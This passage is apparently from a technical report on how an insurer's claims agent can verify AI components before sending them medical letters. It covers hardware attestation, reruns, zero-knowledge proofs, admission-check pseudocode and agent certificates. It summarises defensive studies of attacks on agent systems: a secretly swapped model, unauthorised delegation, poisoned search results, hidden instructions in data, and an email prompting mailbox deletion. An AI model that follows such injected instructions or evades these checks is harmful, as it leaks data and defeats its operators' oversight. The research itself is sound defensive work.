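A large model runs mostly on graphics processors, so a report from the main processor isn't enough. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel's and NVIDIA's protections work together. The Intel processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the owner of the physical machine can't read. The Intel processor signs a report on that virtual machine, and the graphics processor supplies a second report. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors, and the graphics processor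 releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

The insurer would want the reports to cover everything that could change a translation or leak a letter:

| Item to measure | What could happen if the report left it out |
|---|---|
| Firmware on both kinds of processor | An old version with a known flaw could undermine everything else |
| Operating system and serving code | The operator could add a line that saves every letter |
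| Weights | The operator could switch to a cheaper model |
| System prompt and settings | The operator could tell the model to omit earlier illnesses |

The serving code can contain the digest of the approved weights and refuse to load any others, so the processor doesn't have to hash several hundred gigabytes itself. Since the report covers the serving code, it covers the weights too. The same method works for the system prompt. If the prompt changes often, the serving code can add the prompt's digest to the register instead, so the verifier can see which version is in use. An assessor who has read a secret prompt can approve its digest without showing the text to the insurer.

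The insurer also has two companies to check, because the translation company's tool uses a third company's model, which runs on another machine. Attesting the tool's server doesn't cover the model's server, so the tool should attest that server before forwarding a letter. The insurer can't observe this second check, but it can confirm that the tool's server has loaded code that performs the check.

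### Keeping the letter from going elsewhere

A genuine attestation report doesn't protect the insurer's letter if the letter goes to a different machine from the one that produced the report. An intruder could accept the insurer's connection, pass the nonce to a properly protected server and send back that server's report. The report would pass every check, and the intruder would receive the letter.

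To prevent this, the protected server generates a key pair inside the TEE and includes the public key's digest in its signed report. The insurer's software encrypts the letter so only the matching private key can open it. The intruder can still forward the report but can't read the letter, and substituting another key would invalidate the signature. Birkholz and colleagues mention placing the report in an extension of the certificate that a server presents when a connection opens, so existing connection methods can carry it.

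The private key has to stay inside the TEE. If the approved software writes it to an ordinary disk, an administrator can copy it and decrypt letters on an unprotected machine. The attestation report would still be accurate, so somebody has to examine the approved software for mistakes like this.

### How Apple lets outsiders inspect its servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a phone decides which servers may read a request:

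1. The phone asks a load balancer, a machine that distributes work, for some available servers.
2. It checks each server's certificate and compares the server's measurements with the releases in a public transparency log.
3. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each server that passes.
4. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.

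The load balancer never has a key that can decrypt the request. Apple also left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers' software, so its engineers can't use them to read a request while fixing a fault. Only predefined logs and measurements can leave the server. The server deletes the request's data after answering and generates a new random storage encryption key at every restart, which makes any data left in storage unreadable.

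Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might still physically break into one server. Before sealing each server, it photographs the parts at high resolution and sets a switch that detects tampering. It also tries to prevent an attacker from using one compromised server to spy on a chosen person. The request's routing information doesn't identify the user, and another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, so the load balancer can't pick out that person's requests and send them to the compromised server. Each phone also encrypts its request for only a few servers. If it chose 5 of 1,000 at random, a single compromised server could decrypt about 1 request in 200.

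Apple publishes the software image of every production release, and outside researchers can check its measurements against the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual environment where researchers can start a release on a Mac, send requests to demonstration models, and modify and debug the software. This is the same release that phones accept, apart from changes needed to run it on a Mac.

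Apple can publish a release up to 90 days after it enters the log, so a phone may send data to software that no outsider has examined. The log still discourages cheating, because Apple can't later remove the release without detection. Researchers also have to work mostly from compiled programs, since Apple publishes the source code of only some security-critical parts.

An outside researcher received $150,000 for finding a serious vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Attestation wouldn't reveal such a flaw in an approved release, because the measurements would still match the release.

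In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and, according to NVIDIA, its Blackwell graphics processors. Apple no longer owns all the machines, so it keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that software attestation for components that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key should not be enough to forge a complete report. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company also applies its rules on inspection and staff access to the software underneath the virtual machines, rather than relying solely on the processors' protections.

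Few suppliers could copy all of this, because Apple controls the phone, the software and the list of approved releases. A translation company could more easily adopt the central part, which is to publish its releases and have customers' software refuse servers running anything else.

### The cost for large models

Graphics processors with built-in protection have made TEEs far cheaper to use than they were in Schnabl and colleagues' audits, although the measurements vary.

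Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on one H100, equal to 15.0 and 17.5 per cent of normal speed for their two models. They report these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they calculate them relative to the slower, protected speed. They ran the tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off.

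Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 with much larger models:

| Study | Hardware and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7 billion parameters | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 30 billion parameters | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
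| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 397 billion parameters | 11.1% with 4,000-token inputs, 1.9% with 32,000 |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8 billion parameters, standard software | 34–39% |

In the worst cases, most of the slowdown comes from sending commands to the graphics processor, because each command travels through an encrypted channel. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands in each step of writing an answer. Protection added about 12 microseconds per command, or roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without it. Most of this extra time disappears if the software records the commands and replays them as one. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown factor from 2.41 to 1.04.

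Copying each new word back to the main processor can cause another delay. The graphics processor normally starts the next step during the copy, but with protection on, standard software made it wait. NVIDIA's software changes removed nearly all of this delay on a single graphics processor. When several graphics processors share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and no software setting entirely removes the resulting slowdown.

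With inputs of about 1,000 tokens, the loss fell from 14.4 per cent for 256-token answers to about 1 per cent for 2,048-token ones. Translating a four-page letter should therefore be among the uses with a smaller loss. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found that the overhead on NVIDIA's H200 fell with longer inputs and with more requests processed together.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and their best figures depend on careful tuning. They also didn't measure how long attestation takes. Wang and colleagues measured the wait for the first word, which was 21.8 per cent longer for the smaller model and 27.8 per cent longer for the larger one.

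Protected hardware can also sign records of earlier steps. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison describes certificates for training, tuning and testing. Her company, EQTY Lab, says the certificates use 10 per cent of the computing, but this is a vendor's figure and Morrison doesn't break it down in the talk.

### Whom the insurer still has to trust

With attestation, the insurer depends less on the translation company but now depends on the chip maker, which decides how its processors protect their keys and issues the certificates that verifiers accept. An attacker who obtained a signing key from the factory or a processor could forge a report for a machine with no protection.

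The insurer also depends on whoever publishes the approved values. If the translation company supplies its own list, it can approve a release that saves every letter, and a server running that release will match the list. The assessor who certified the tool would be a better source. The draft certificate contains digests of the tool, the model and its instructions, which the verifier could use as its approved values. A match in October would show that the software tested in March had been loaded for this letter.

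An attestation of the software loaded at startup wouldn't show whether anyone had interfered with it since. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running program, the register may still contain the original measurements. Restarting the server regularly limits how long an intrusion can last, but an attacker can use the same flaw again if nobody fixes it.

An attested machine can run a harmful model exactly as its developer intended. If the weights already had a backdoor when their digest was approved, the digest will still match. It will also match if the model reads a letter containing hidden instructions and follows them, because the digest doesn't cover inputs. The trusted execution environment keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering the computation, but it doesn't check whether the computation is harmful.

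### When someone can touch the server

In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on Intel and AMD TEEs that used an inexpensive device placed between a server's processor and its memory. One attack, TEE.fail, recovered keys used to sign attestation reports, which would let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also showed that the attack could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors.

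Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent attacks of this kind. That is fair, but it leaves a gap if the supplier runs its own servers, because the supplier's staff can open the machines. RFC 9334 similarly suggests that a verifier may want to trust only particular devices in secure places, not every device a manufacturer made.

The insurer could ask the translation company to rent protected machines from a large cloud provider. The translation company's staff would then have no physical access to the machines, and the cloud provider would have less reason to attack one customer's letters. The insurer would have to trust the provider's employees and the security of its buildings. It would also need evidence that the machine was in one of those buildings, since someone could use a stolen key anywhere.

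### Rerunning recorded answers

The insurer could also have someone rerun some of the translations. The provider saves each letter, its translation, the model's digest, the settings and the random seed. Before anyone chooses which translations to check, the provider publishes a digest of the records so it can't alter them later without detection. A checker with a trusted copy of the model then reruns a random sample.

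Suppose the provider sends 5 per cent of 10,000 letters to a cheaper model, and the checker reruns 100 at random. If each rerun reliably reveals a substitution, the checker's chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. The comparison from outside needed about 900 queries to do nearly as well. But if the provider mistranslates one chosen claimant's letter, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the sample includes it.

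The checker can give the model the letter and the recorded translation together, and the model can calculate in one pass how likely each recorded word was. This takes much less time than producing the translation again word by word, though the checker still needs hardware large enough to run the model.

Even an honest provider's answer may not match exactly, because of the same rounding differences that complicate rerunning a model's training. When a model is answering prompts, these differences can depend on how many requests the graphics processor is handling. Once two answers differ by a word, everything after it can differ too. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter model, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102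 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. The provider and the checker may also need the same hardware and software, which is hard to arrange between competitors.

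A tolerant check avoids this overhead by measuring how plausibly rounding explains each difference. Suppose the checker's model gives "seizures" a score of 5.01 and "fits" a score of 5.00. Rounding could easily reverse their order. But if it gives "no" a score of 9 and "a" a score of 4, rounding wouldn't explain an "a" in the recorded translation. A different model produces more differences that rounding can't explain.

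Karvonen and colleagues developed a method like this in *DiFR* (2025) and reported that it could almost perfectly distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original within 300 tokens. In TOPLOC, a method Ong and colleagues proposed the same year, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,000-token translation would need about 8 kilobytes. In their tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, without false alarms. A provider might still evade either method by designing its substitute to stay just inside the tolerance.

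The checker also needs the weights and the letters. If the model is open, the weights are available and the translation company could do the checking itself. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust the checker with its most valuable files. A TEE could keep them secret during the check, but both parties would then depend on the chip maker again. In either case, rerunning the model wouldn't show whether the original provider had kept a copy of the letters.

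### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights or asking the customer to trust special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave this answer for this input. The customer checks the proof with a small program.

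Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4);
- B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2);
- C has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8).

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3. Multiplying B by them gives (2, 7), and multiplying A by the result gives (16, 34). Multiplying C by 1 and 3 also gives (16, 34), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the first number in C from 4 to 5, the last calculation would have given (17, 34), and the claim would have failed. The provider mustn't know the random numbers beforehand, or it could choose errors that cancel out.

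Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. Proof systems for language models extend the idea to a whole chain of calculations and use cryptography to hide the weights. Rounding and exponentials don't fit this shortcut and need additional proofs, and the provider has to commit to billions of weights, so producing the proof takes much longer than running the model.

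*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Liang and colleagues' faster system also handles a model of that size, but it proves how well the model predicts a text, not that the model generated one. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 letters would keep one machine busy for more than three months.

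Proof systems usually convert the model's fractions to whole numbers, which can change its answers slightly. An assessor should test the converted model, because the proof covers that version. The proof also depends on the program that describes the model's calculations. If that program omits a rule, such as the one requiring the model to pick the highest-scoring word, a false answer could pass verification.

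The provider still reads the letter to translate it, so the claimant has no privacy from the provider. "Zero-knowledge" here means only that the proof hides the model's weights from the customer.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Hardware attestation | Rerunning | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer trusts | The chip maker, the physical host and the source of approved values | The checker and its copy of the model | The cryptography and the proof program |
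| What the method establishes | Which software the machine loaded | That a recorded answer fits the model, within a tolerance | That the committed model produced this answer |
| Cost | About 1–3% of throughput in the best tests, over 30% in the worst | One further pass for each answer checked | Minutes for each pass of a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Are the weights secret? | Yes, if the software protects them | Not from the checker | Yes |
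| Can the method hide the letter from the operator? | Yes, if the approved software doesn't leak it | No | No |

Attestation suits the insurer best because it can finish before the insurer sends the letter and can keep the server's operator from reading it. The insurer could add random reruns, which don't depend on the server's signing key. If somebody stole that key and substituted a cheaper model, the reruns could expose the substitution, but not the theft of any letters. To avoid showing claimants' letters to the checker, the insurer could send invented letters through the service and have only those rerun, provided the operator couldn't tell them from real ones.

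Zero-knowledge proofs would be more practical for a much smaller model, such as one that scores insurance claims for fraud from a few dozen numbers. If a claimant disputed a score, the insurer could prove that it had used the same committed model for everyone, without publishing a model that fraudsters could study.

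## The check made when an agent connects to a component

By October the insurer may hold an assessor's certificate for the translation tool, a build record and a report from the server's hardware. The claims agent has a second or two to decide whether this evidence justifies sending the tool a letter that mentions a psychiatric hospital stay. It decides through an admission check, which runs before any data leaves and allows the component, limits what it may receive, or refuses it.

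The check should run in ordinary software outside the model, because the model might ignore a failed check.

### The steps in order

The insurer's check could look like this:

```
admit(tool, data, action):
    policy = the insurer's rules for this kind of data and action
    component = the tool's entry in the insurer's registry

    if there is no entry:
        return decide(REFUSE, "unknown component")
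    if the server can't prove that it holds the expected key:
        return decide(REFUSE, "wrong identity")

    running = digest from a fresh hardware report, or of the local files
    established = nothing

    for each attestation about the component:
        ignore it if:
            the signature fails or the signer isn't on the trust list
            it covers a different digest from "running"
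            it has expired or is older than the policy allows
            the signer has revoked it, or its status is unknown
        if it reports a failure on a required property:
            return decide(REFUSE, that property)
        add to "established" each property that it claims
            and that this signer may vouch for

    missing = policy.required minus established
    if nothing is missing:
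        return decide(ALLOW, established)
    if the policy permits a reduced request without the missing items:
        return decide(LIMIT, missing)
    return decide(REFUSE, missing)

decide(result, reason):
    log the time, component, policy, evidence, result and reason
    return result
```

The rule about what a signer may vouch for comes from Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, which deals with releasing software, firmware and circuit boards. Koch gives each source of evidence a list of properties it can establish, and counts only the overlap:

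properties counted = properties claimed ∩ properties the source may establish

An insurer may trust an assessor only to test translations. If that assessor's certificate claims both "tested on discharge letters" and "keeps no copies", only the first claim counts. Koch's strict version rejects the whole certificate because it includes a claim the assessor isn't trusted to make. Koch also lets a failed result override a passing one for the same claim, so a supplier can't use a good test to hide a bad one. Koch presents this as a design and doesn't claim that it has worked better than the alternatives in production.

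### One letter accepted and one refused

Suppose the insurer's policy lets a tool translate psychiatric information only if somebody has tested the tool on discharge letters, somebody has confirmed that it keeps no copies, and it runs on protected hardware. On 14 October the agent is preparing to send the letter about the knee operation.

| Step | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | An entry for the translation tool, approved in March | Continue |
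| Identity | The server proves that it holds the company's key | Continue |
| Hardware report | A fresh report, with a running digest beginning 2cf24dba | Protected hardware established |
| Assessor's certificate | Same digest, expires in March 2027, not revoked | Testing established |
| Security reviewer's statement | Same digest, and the release stores no letters | No copies established |
| Policy | Nothing missing | Allow |

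The agent encrypts the letter with the key in the hardware report and sends it. This approval covers the translation of one letter. If the English text comes back with a request for the claimant's earlier records, sending them would be a new action requiring a new check.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for authorizing every tool call instead of authorizing the agent once at connection. A credential shows which agent is asking, but the agent may still lack permission for this request on behalf of this user. They also point out that checking each call separately doesn't stop a series of permissible calls from adding up to more than anyone meant to allow, and they list limits on such totals among the main unresolved gaps.

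A week later, the agent has another hospital letter to translate. The translation company has moved to version 4.3, whose digest begins 185f8db3. The server has the right key and its hardware report is genuine, but the assessor's certificate and the reviewer's statement both cover version 4.2, so the software ignores them. It finds two required properties missing and refuses the connection.

The insurer has no evidence about version 4.3 yet, though it may be better than 4.2. The log lists the two documents the claims handler needs to request. For translating a blank hospital form, the policy could have allowed the same tool with far less evidence. It might also have allowed a limited request, such as one page about the knee with the claimant's name removed.

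Koch would record such decisions in a receipt containing the exact version, the policy's digest, the evidence the software accepted or rejected, any human approvals, and the reasons. The insurer shouldn't copy the letter into the receipt, because the receipt would then need as much protection as the letter. It could store the letter's digest instead. A digest can hide the contents of a long letter but not a date of birth, since a computer can hash all 36,525 dates in a century and find the match almost instantly.

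### Signed Agent Cards

Some of the insurer's components are agents that accept whole tasks from other agents. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives them a common way to exchange tasks and results. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it.

In July 2025, version 0.3 of the protocol added optional signatures for these cards. An insurer that wants signed cards should therefore require them in its own policy.

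A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent has the skills listed on its card or which model it runs. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, A2A left decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols, and had gaps in its handling of access token lifetimes, token permissions and user consent.

### Certificates that list an agent's tools

An ordinary certificate stays valid when an agent gains new tools. The translation company could add an email tool to its agent in October, and the insurer would see the same name and key as in March.

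*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that also contains the model's identity and a digest of the agent's complete tool list. The list gives each tool's identifier, version, permissions and code digest. If the agent gains a tool or a tool's code changes, the digest of the list no longer matches and the agent loses access until somebody authorises the new list. New conversations and memories don't affect the digest, because they change what the agent chooses to do but not what it is able to do.

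This certificate is one part of a larger system with three requirements:

1. Capability integrity: an agent's identity must include its model and all its tools, and any change must require new approval.
2. Behavioural verifiability: an outsider must be able to check afterwards that the declared model produced the output, usually by rerunning it.
3. Interaction auditability: the agents must keep signed, linked records of their exchanges, so that nobody can secretly alter the history.

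The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Zhou ran the same prompts repeatedly, with each model's deliberate randomness set to zero, and measured how often two answers had the same character in the same position. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1, but Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Pairs of answers from different providers' models averaged 0.114, so a genuine rerun of Kimi K2.5 matches the original answer only slightly better than an answer from another provider's model would.

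### Five attacks on a research pipeline

Zhou tested the system in March 2026 on a set of agents that researched a question and wrote up the answer. In the smallest version, a coordinator directed five specialists, and Zhou launched five attacks while they worked:

| Attack | How the system detected it |
|---|---|
| A tool server offered an extra tool for writing files | The tool list's digest changed |
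| The analysis agent secretly used a cheaper model | A rerun with the declared model gave a different answer |
| The writing agent passed work to an unregistered agent | The writer had no right to delegate and the new agent had no valid certificate |
| Somebody altered a record in the log | The chain of digests broke |
| Poisoned search results spread from agent to agent | The log let an investigator trace them back three steps |

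The system detected all five, while a baseline using MCP with OAuth, a common standard for granting access, detected none. There were no false alarms in 100 runs without an attack, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

The checks added about 10.8 milliseconds to a run of 8.7 seconds. Writing the 21 log entries took 9.4 of those milliseconds, leaving about 1.4 for the checks on certificates and tools. With 20 agents, the total added time rose to 48.3 milliseconds. Neither total includes rerunning a model to check its answer, which took about 1.2 seconds for the cheaper model. Doing this for every answer would roughly double what an operator pays for each one.

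"Detected" also covers two outcomes in this test. The changed tool list stopped the agent before it could use the new tool, but the log only helped somebody find the poisoned search results after they had spread. A revised version of the paper says that the system doesn't prevent such attacks as they happen, and leaves the poisoned results out of its live test. In that test, the system detected all seven attacks and added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

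The test left out several threats that matter to the insurer:

- Zhou assumed that the certificate authorities, people and organisations above the agents were honest, so nobody tested a stolen authority key.
- All the agents came under one root authority, whereas the insurer and the translation company are separate businesses.
- None of the attacks used a revoked certificate.
- For a closed-source tool, the digest covers only its public description, so it stays the same when the supplier alters the code. Zhou suggests reruns as a way to notice such changes.
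- The system doesn't examine the content that agents send. An agent could leak a letter through a tool on its approved list.

### Clearance documents for MCP servers

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each MCP server publish a signed clearance document stating the most sensitive kind of data it may handle. A server's tool list doesn't establish whether a tool should receive medical records, for example. The clearance documents aren't part of MCP, and hosts that don't recognize them ignore them. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells a secured system for running agents and already uses these documents.

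The document contains the server's name, publisher, version and clearance level. Each industry can use its own scale, and the one for healthcare runs from 0 to 4:

| Rank | Healthcare level |
|---|---|
| 0 | Public |
| 1 | Internal |
| 2 | Protected health information |
| 3 | Sensitive protected health information |
| 4 | Research under embargo |

The insurer might put the psychiatric history at level 3. Its software fetches the translation server's document and looks up the signer in a fixed list of trusted keys. The list also gives the levels each signer may vouch for, so a signer approved only up to level 1 can't certify a server for level 3. If the signature is valid and the server's level is at least 3, the server passes.

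After admission, the insurer's software still blocks the agent from using any tool on the server that isn't on the insurer's list of permitted tools. Metere's example is Google's Gmail server, which publishes no clearance document. Enclawed registers that server separately, with tools for reading messages and drafting replies. If a malicious email leads the model to try to delete the whole mailbox, the software blocks the request before it reaches Google.

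A clearance level is a signed claim about how much to trust a server, and it contains no evidence of how the server treats the data. The document has a version number but no digest of the running software. A publisher can also leave out the list of internet hosts for which the document is valid. A stranger could then copy the translation company's document onto another server, where it would pass the same signature and level checks. The insurer should refuse documents without a host list.

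### Checking the build before the model runs

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) describes a system that performs several of these checks before the agent's model runs. Software verifies the caller's key and certificate, then compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with an approved build. If any of the three differs, it refuses the request. The system applies further rules to each tool call and records the actions it allows in a signed log.

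Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents, and ran most of their attacks inside one of them and the rest between two. They tried 14 attacks on five different models, using five wordings and three repetitions of each. The system stopped 84 per cent of attempts, compared with 43 per cent when there were no checks and an attack failed only if the model refused to go along with it. The results for attacks on the agent's build were much clearer than that average:

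| Attack | Stopped before the build check was added | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Editing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data | 52% | 52% |

The replacement model did its job, so its behaviour did not reveal the switch. Hidden instructions still succeeded about half the time because the model following them was the approved one, with its approved tools and prompt. Two models stopped none of these attacks, while another stopped 93 per cent.

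Together, the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before. Language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and four of the five judges were also among the models tested. This matters less for the build check, where the software makes an exact comparison, than for attacks whose success is open to interpretation.

The 100 per cent figures come from very favourable conditions. Nguyen and Husain say that their checks were "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". The simulation ran every organisation in one program, so no separate machine could misreport what it was running. The result shows that the software refuses a changed build when the change is reported accurately. The tool check was also fairly weak because it compared the names of the code's module and function, so an edited function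 that kept its name would probably have passed.

The package that Nguyen and Husain released uses signed reports, but they didn't test it in these experiments. The calling agent's own host produces the report, so a compromised host can describe the approved build while running another. Hardware attestation could make the report harder to falsify, but the package doesn't include it.

### Calls after a revocation

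An approval can go out of date between the check and the call. Suppose the claims agent makes 200 calls an hour to the translation tool and its software checks the tool's certificate once an hour. If the authority revokes the certificate just after a check, the agent can make up to 200 more calls before the next check. If revocations happen at random times, the agent makes about 100 calls on average after a revocation.

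| How often the software checks | Most calls after a revocation | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 200 | 24 |
| Every 5 minutes | 17 | 288 |
| Every minute | 4 | 1,440 |
| Before every call | Only calls already under way | 4,800 |

The insurer could check before every call that includes medical records, but only hourly for a tool that converts dates. Another option is a certificate that expires after 15 minutes unless the authority renews it. If the authority stops renewing it, the agent can make at most 50 more calls, even if no revocation notice arrives.

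Frequent checks don't help until somebody notices the problem and revokes the certificate. If a thief steals the company's key at 9:00, the company revokes the certificate at 12:05, and the agent's first hourly check after that is at 1:00, the agent makes 800 calls between the theft and that check. Only about 183 come after the revocation. The other 617 would have gone through even if the agent had checked before every call.

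The insurer also has to decide what happens when the revocation service doesn't respond. If the software assumes the certificate is still valid, a thief who can block the service can keep using a revoked one. If it refuses every call, an ordinary outage stops the claims department from working. The pseudocode above ignores evidence whose status is unknown, which is the safer choice for psychiatric records. A short grace period would be reasonable for something like currency conversion.

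Koch recommends checking again immediately before the action, because a genuine approval can be out of date. Koch also distinguishes permission to act from evidence that the action happened. If the connection fails while the agent is sending the letter, the insurer should log the outcome as unknown and treat the letter as disclosed, because it may have arrived.

Revocation is one of the less developed parts of all three systems. Zhou's software includes a revocation step, but none of the reported attacks tested it. Metere leaves the revocation and freshness of individual clearance documents for future work. Nguyen and Husain tested revoking a whole organisation but haven't built a way to distribute revocations between organisations.

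### What happens beyond the first agent

The claims agent can check the translation tool, but the tool sends the letter to another company's model. That company might use a separate agent to read tables or look up medicine names. The insurer connects only to the translation tool and may not know the others exist.

Permissions can narrow as work passes along such a chain. In Zhou's system, each agent's certificate limits how many further levels of delegation it can create. The claims agent might have a limit of 2, the translation tool 1 and the model company's agent 0. The last agent can't delegate further, and no agent can grant more access than it has. If the claims agent can read only one claimant's file, it can't authorise the translation tool to read another.

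These limits control access to the insurer's systems but not to copies of the letter. Once the translation company has the text, it can send it to anyone without the insurer's permission. For a related reason, Surapani and colleagues keep separate maps of authority and information. The authority map shows who gave permission to whom, and the information map shows where content came from and where it can go.

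Verifying the output raises a similar problem. Suppose one agent extracts the text, a second translates it and a third summarises the translation. If the insurer can't verify the translator, proof that the summary matches the translation is of little use, because the translation may be wrong. Zhou calls this chain verifiability, meaning that one unverifiable agent in the middle breaks the verification of everything after it. Zhou recommends putting a checkpoint there, such as a human reviewer, protected hardware or a second agent doing the same work.

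In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the system checked the build of only the first agent that a request reached. They say a real deployment should check each receiving agent and send the necessary signatures at every step. The insurer could agree to use the translation tool only if the tool runs its own admission check on each company it uses, returns the signed results with the translation, and stops if any check fails. Hardware attestation could confirm that the tool's server runs this check.

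Some companies would resist sharing a full list of their suppliers, because competitors could use it. They could instead return a trusted assessor's signature confirming that every supplier passed, without naming the suppliers. The insurer would then depend on the assessor's judgement of companies that the insurer couldn't identify.

### Agreeing on keys and formats

An admission check between companies works only if they accept some of the same keys. The three systems arrange this differently:

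| System | Format | Whose key the insurer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | A standard certificate with extra fields | A root authority above both companies |
| Metere | A signed text file | Any signer on the insurer's own list |
| Nguyen and Husain | Signed identity tokens and build reports | The other company's own authority |

Nguyen and Husain's approach needs no central authority that everyone trusts, but each pair of organisations has to exchange keys beforehand. Eight organisations need 28 exchanges, and 1,000 need 499,500. This suits an insurer and its regular suppliers better than an agent that discovers an unfamiliar tool during a claim. Organisations that haven't exchanged keys would need to rely on authorities they both already accept, much as browsers and websites do.

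The translation company and the insurer also have to agree on what the signed statements mean. They need the same scale for medical data, the same way to compute a digest of a system prompt, and the same rule for when a model counts as changed. Assessors' certificates and chip makers' hardware reports have to be in a format the insurer's software can read. The model company has to accept the format too, or the evidence will cover the translation tool but not the model it uses.

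Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the relevant standards in April 2026. They considered SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived credentials, and the related WIMSE work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) ready for use. These methods identify a program but don't determine what it may do. OAuth could pass permission from a user to one agent, but it had no standard way to verify a longer chain of delegation. AIMS, an individual draft submitted to the IETF's WIMSE group, was meant to combine existing standards for agents, but its security sections were still marked "TODO".

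The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. It had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, and its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no instructions for building a system.

Reviews from later in 2026 suggest that the parts still didn't work together. Koch's survey, which closed on 23 September, found that MCP left robust authorisation and many security controls to the developers who use it. On 15 October, Nguyen and Husain checked several open-source tools for managing agents and found none that let one organisation verify the model and tools of another's agent.

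Their own package uses identity tokens from the WIMSE work and puts its build reports in Entity Attestation Tokens, a format that the IETF published in 2025. Two companies could therefore exchange reports today without inventing a new kind of signature, but they would still have to agree privately on how to describe a model, its tools and its prompt.

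## Whether agents should refuse components they cannot verify

The claims agent refused version 4.3 of the translation tool because two documents were missing. If the insurer applied the same rule to everything its agent uses, the agent would refuse most available components, since few suppliers offer such evidence. Someone at the insurer has to decide what the agent may do when that evidence is missing.

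### Three policies

The strictest policy is to refuse every component that fails a check. The best argument for it is that nobody can undo a leak. If the insurer wrongly refuses a good tool, a claims handler waits a day for a human translator, but if it accepts a bad one, a stranger permanently has a claimant's psychiatric history. A flat rule is also easy to enforce in software, and an attacker can't get round it by making a request look harmless. It puts pressure on suppliers to sign their tools, which they have little reason to do while customers accept unsigned ones.

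The insurer could instead ask for evidence in proportion to the harm that could result. It might demand a certificate and a hardware report before sending a psychiatric history, but only a known address before looking up an exchange rate. Assessors have limited time, and this policy reserves it for exchanges where a mistake would do serious harm. Thoughtworks takes roughly this view, arguing that trust is a matter of degree and that reviewed code from a known team deserves more of it than an unfamiliar package. The policy depends on somebody judging the stakes correctly beforehand.

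A third option is to rely mainly on containment, which means assuming that any component may be hostile and limiting the damage it could do. Much of the case for containment is that verification can fail. The malicious TanStack packages had valid build records, and a signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it. A limit on what a tool can reach works whether the tool was malicious from the start, was compromised later or merely has a bug. The insurer can also impose the limit without waiting for suppliers to sign anything. But containment works badly when a component needs the sensitive data to do its job, as a translator does.

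### What the official guidance recommends

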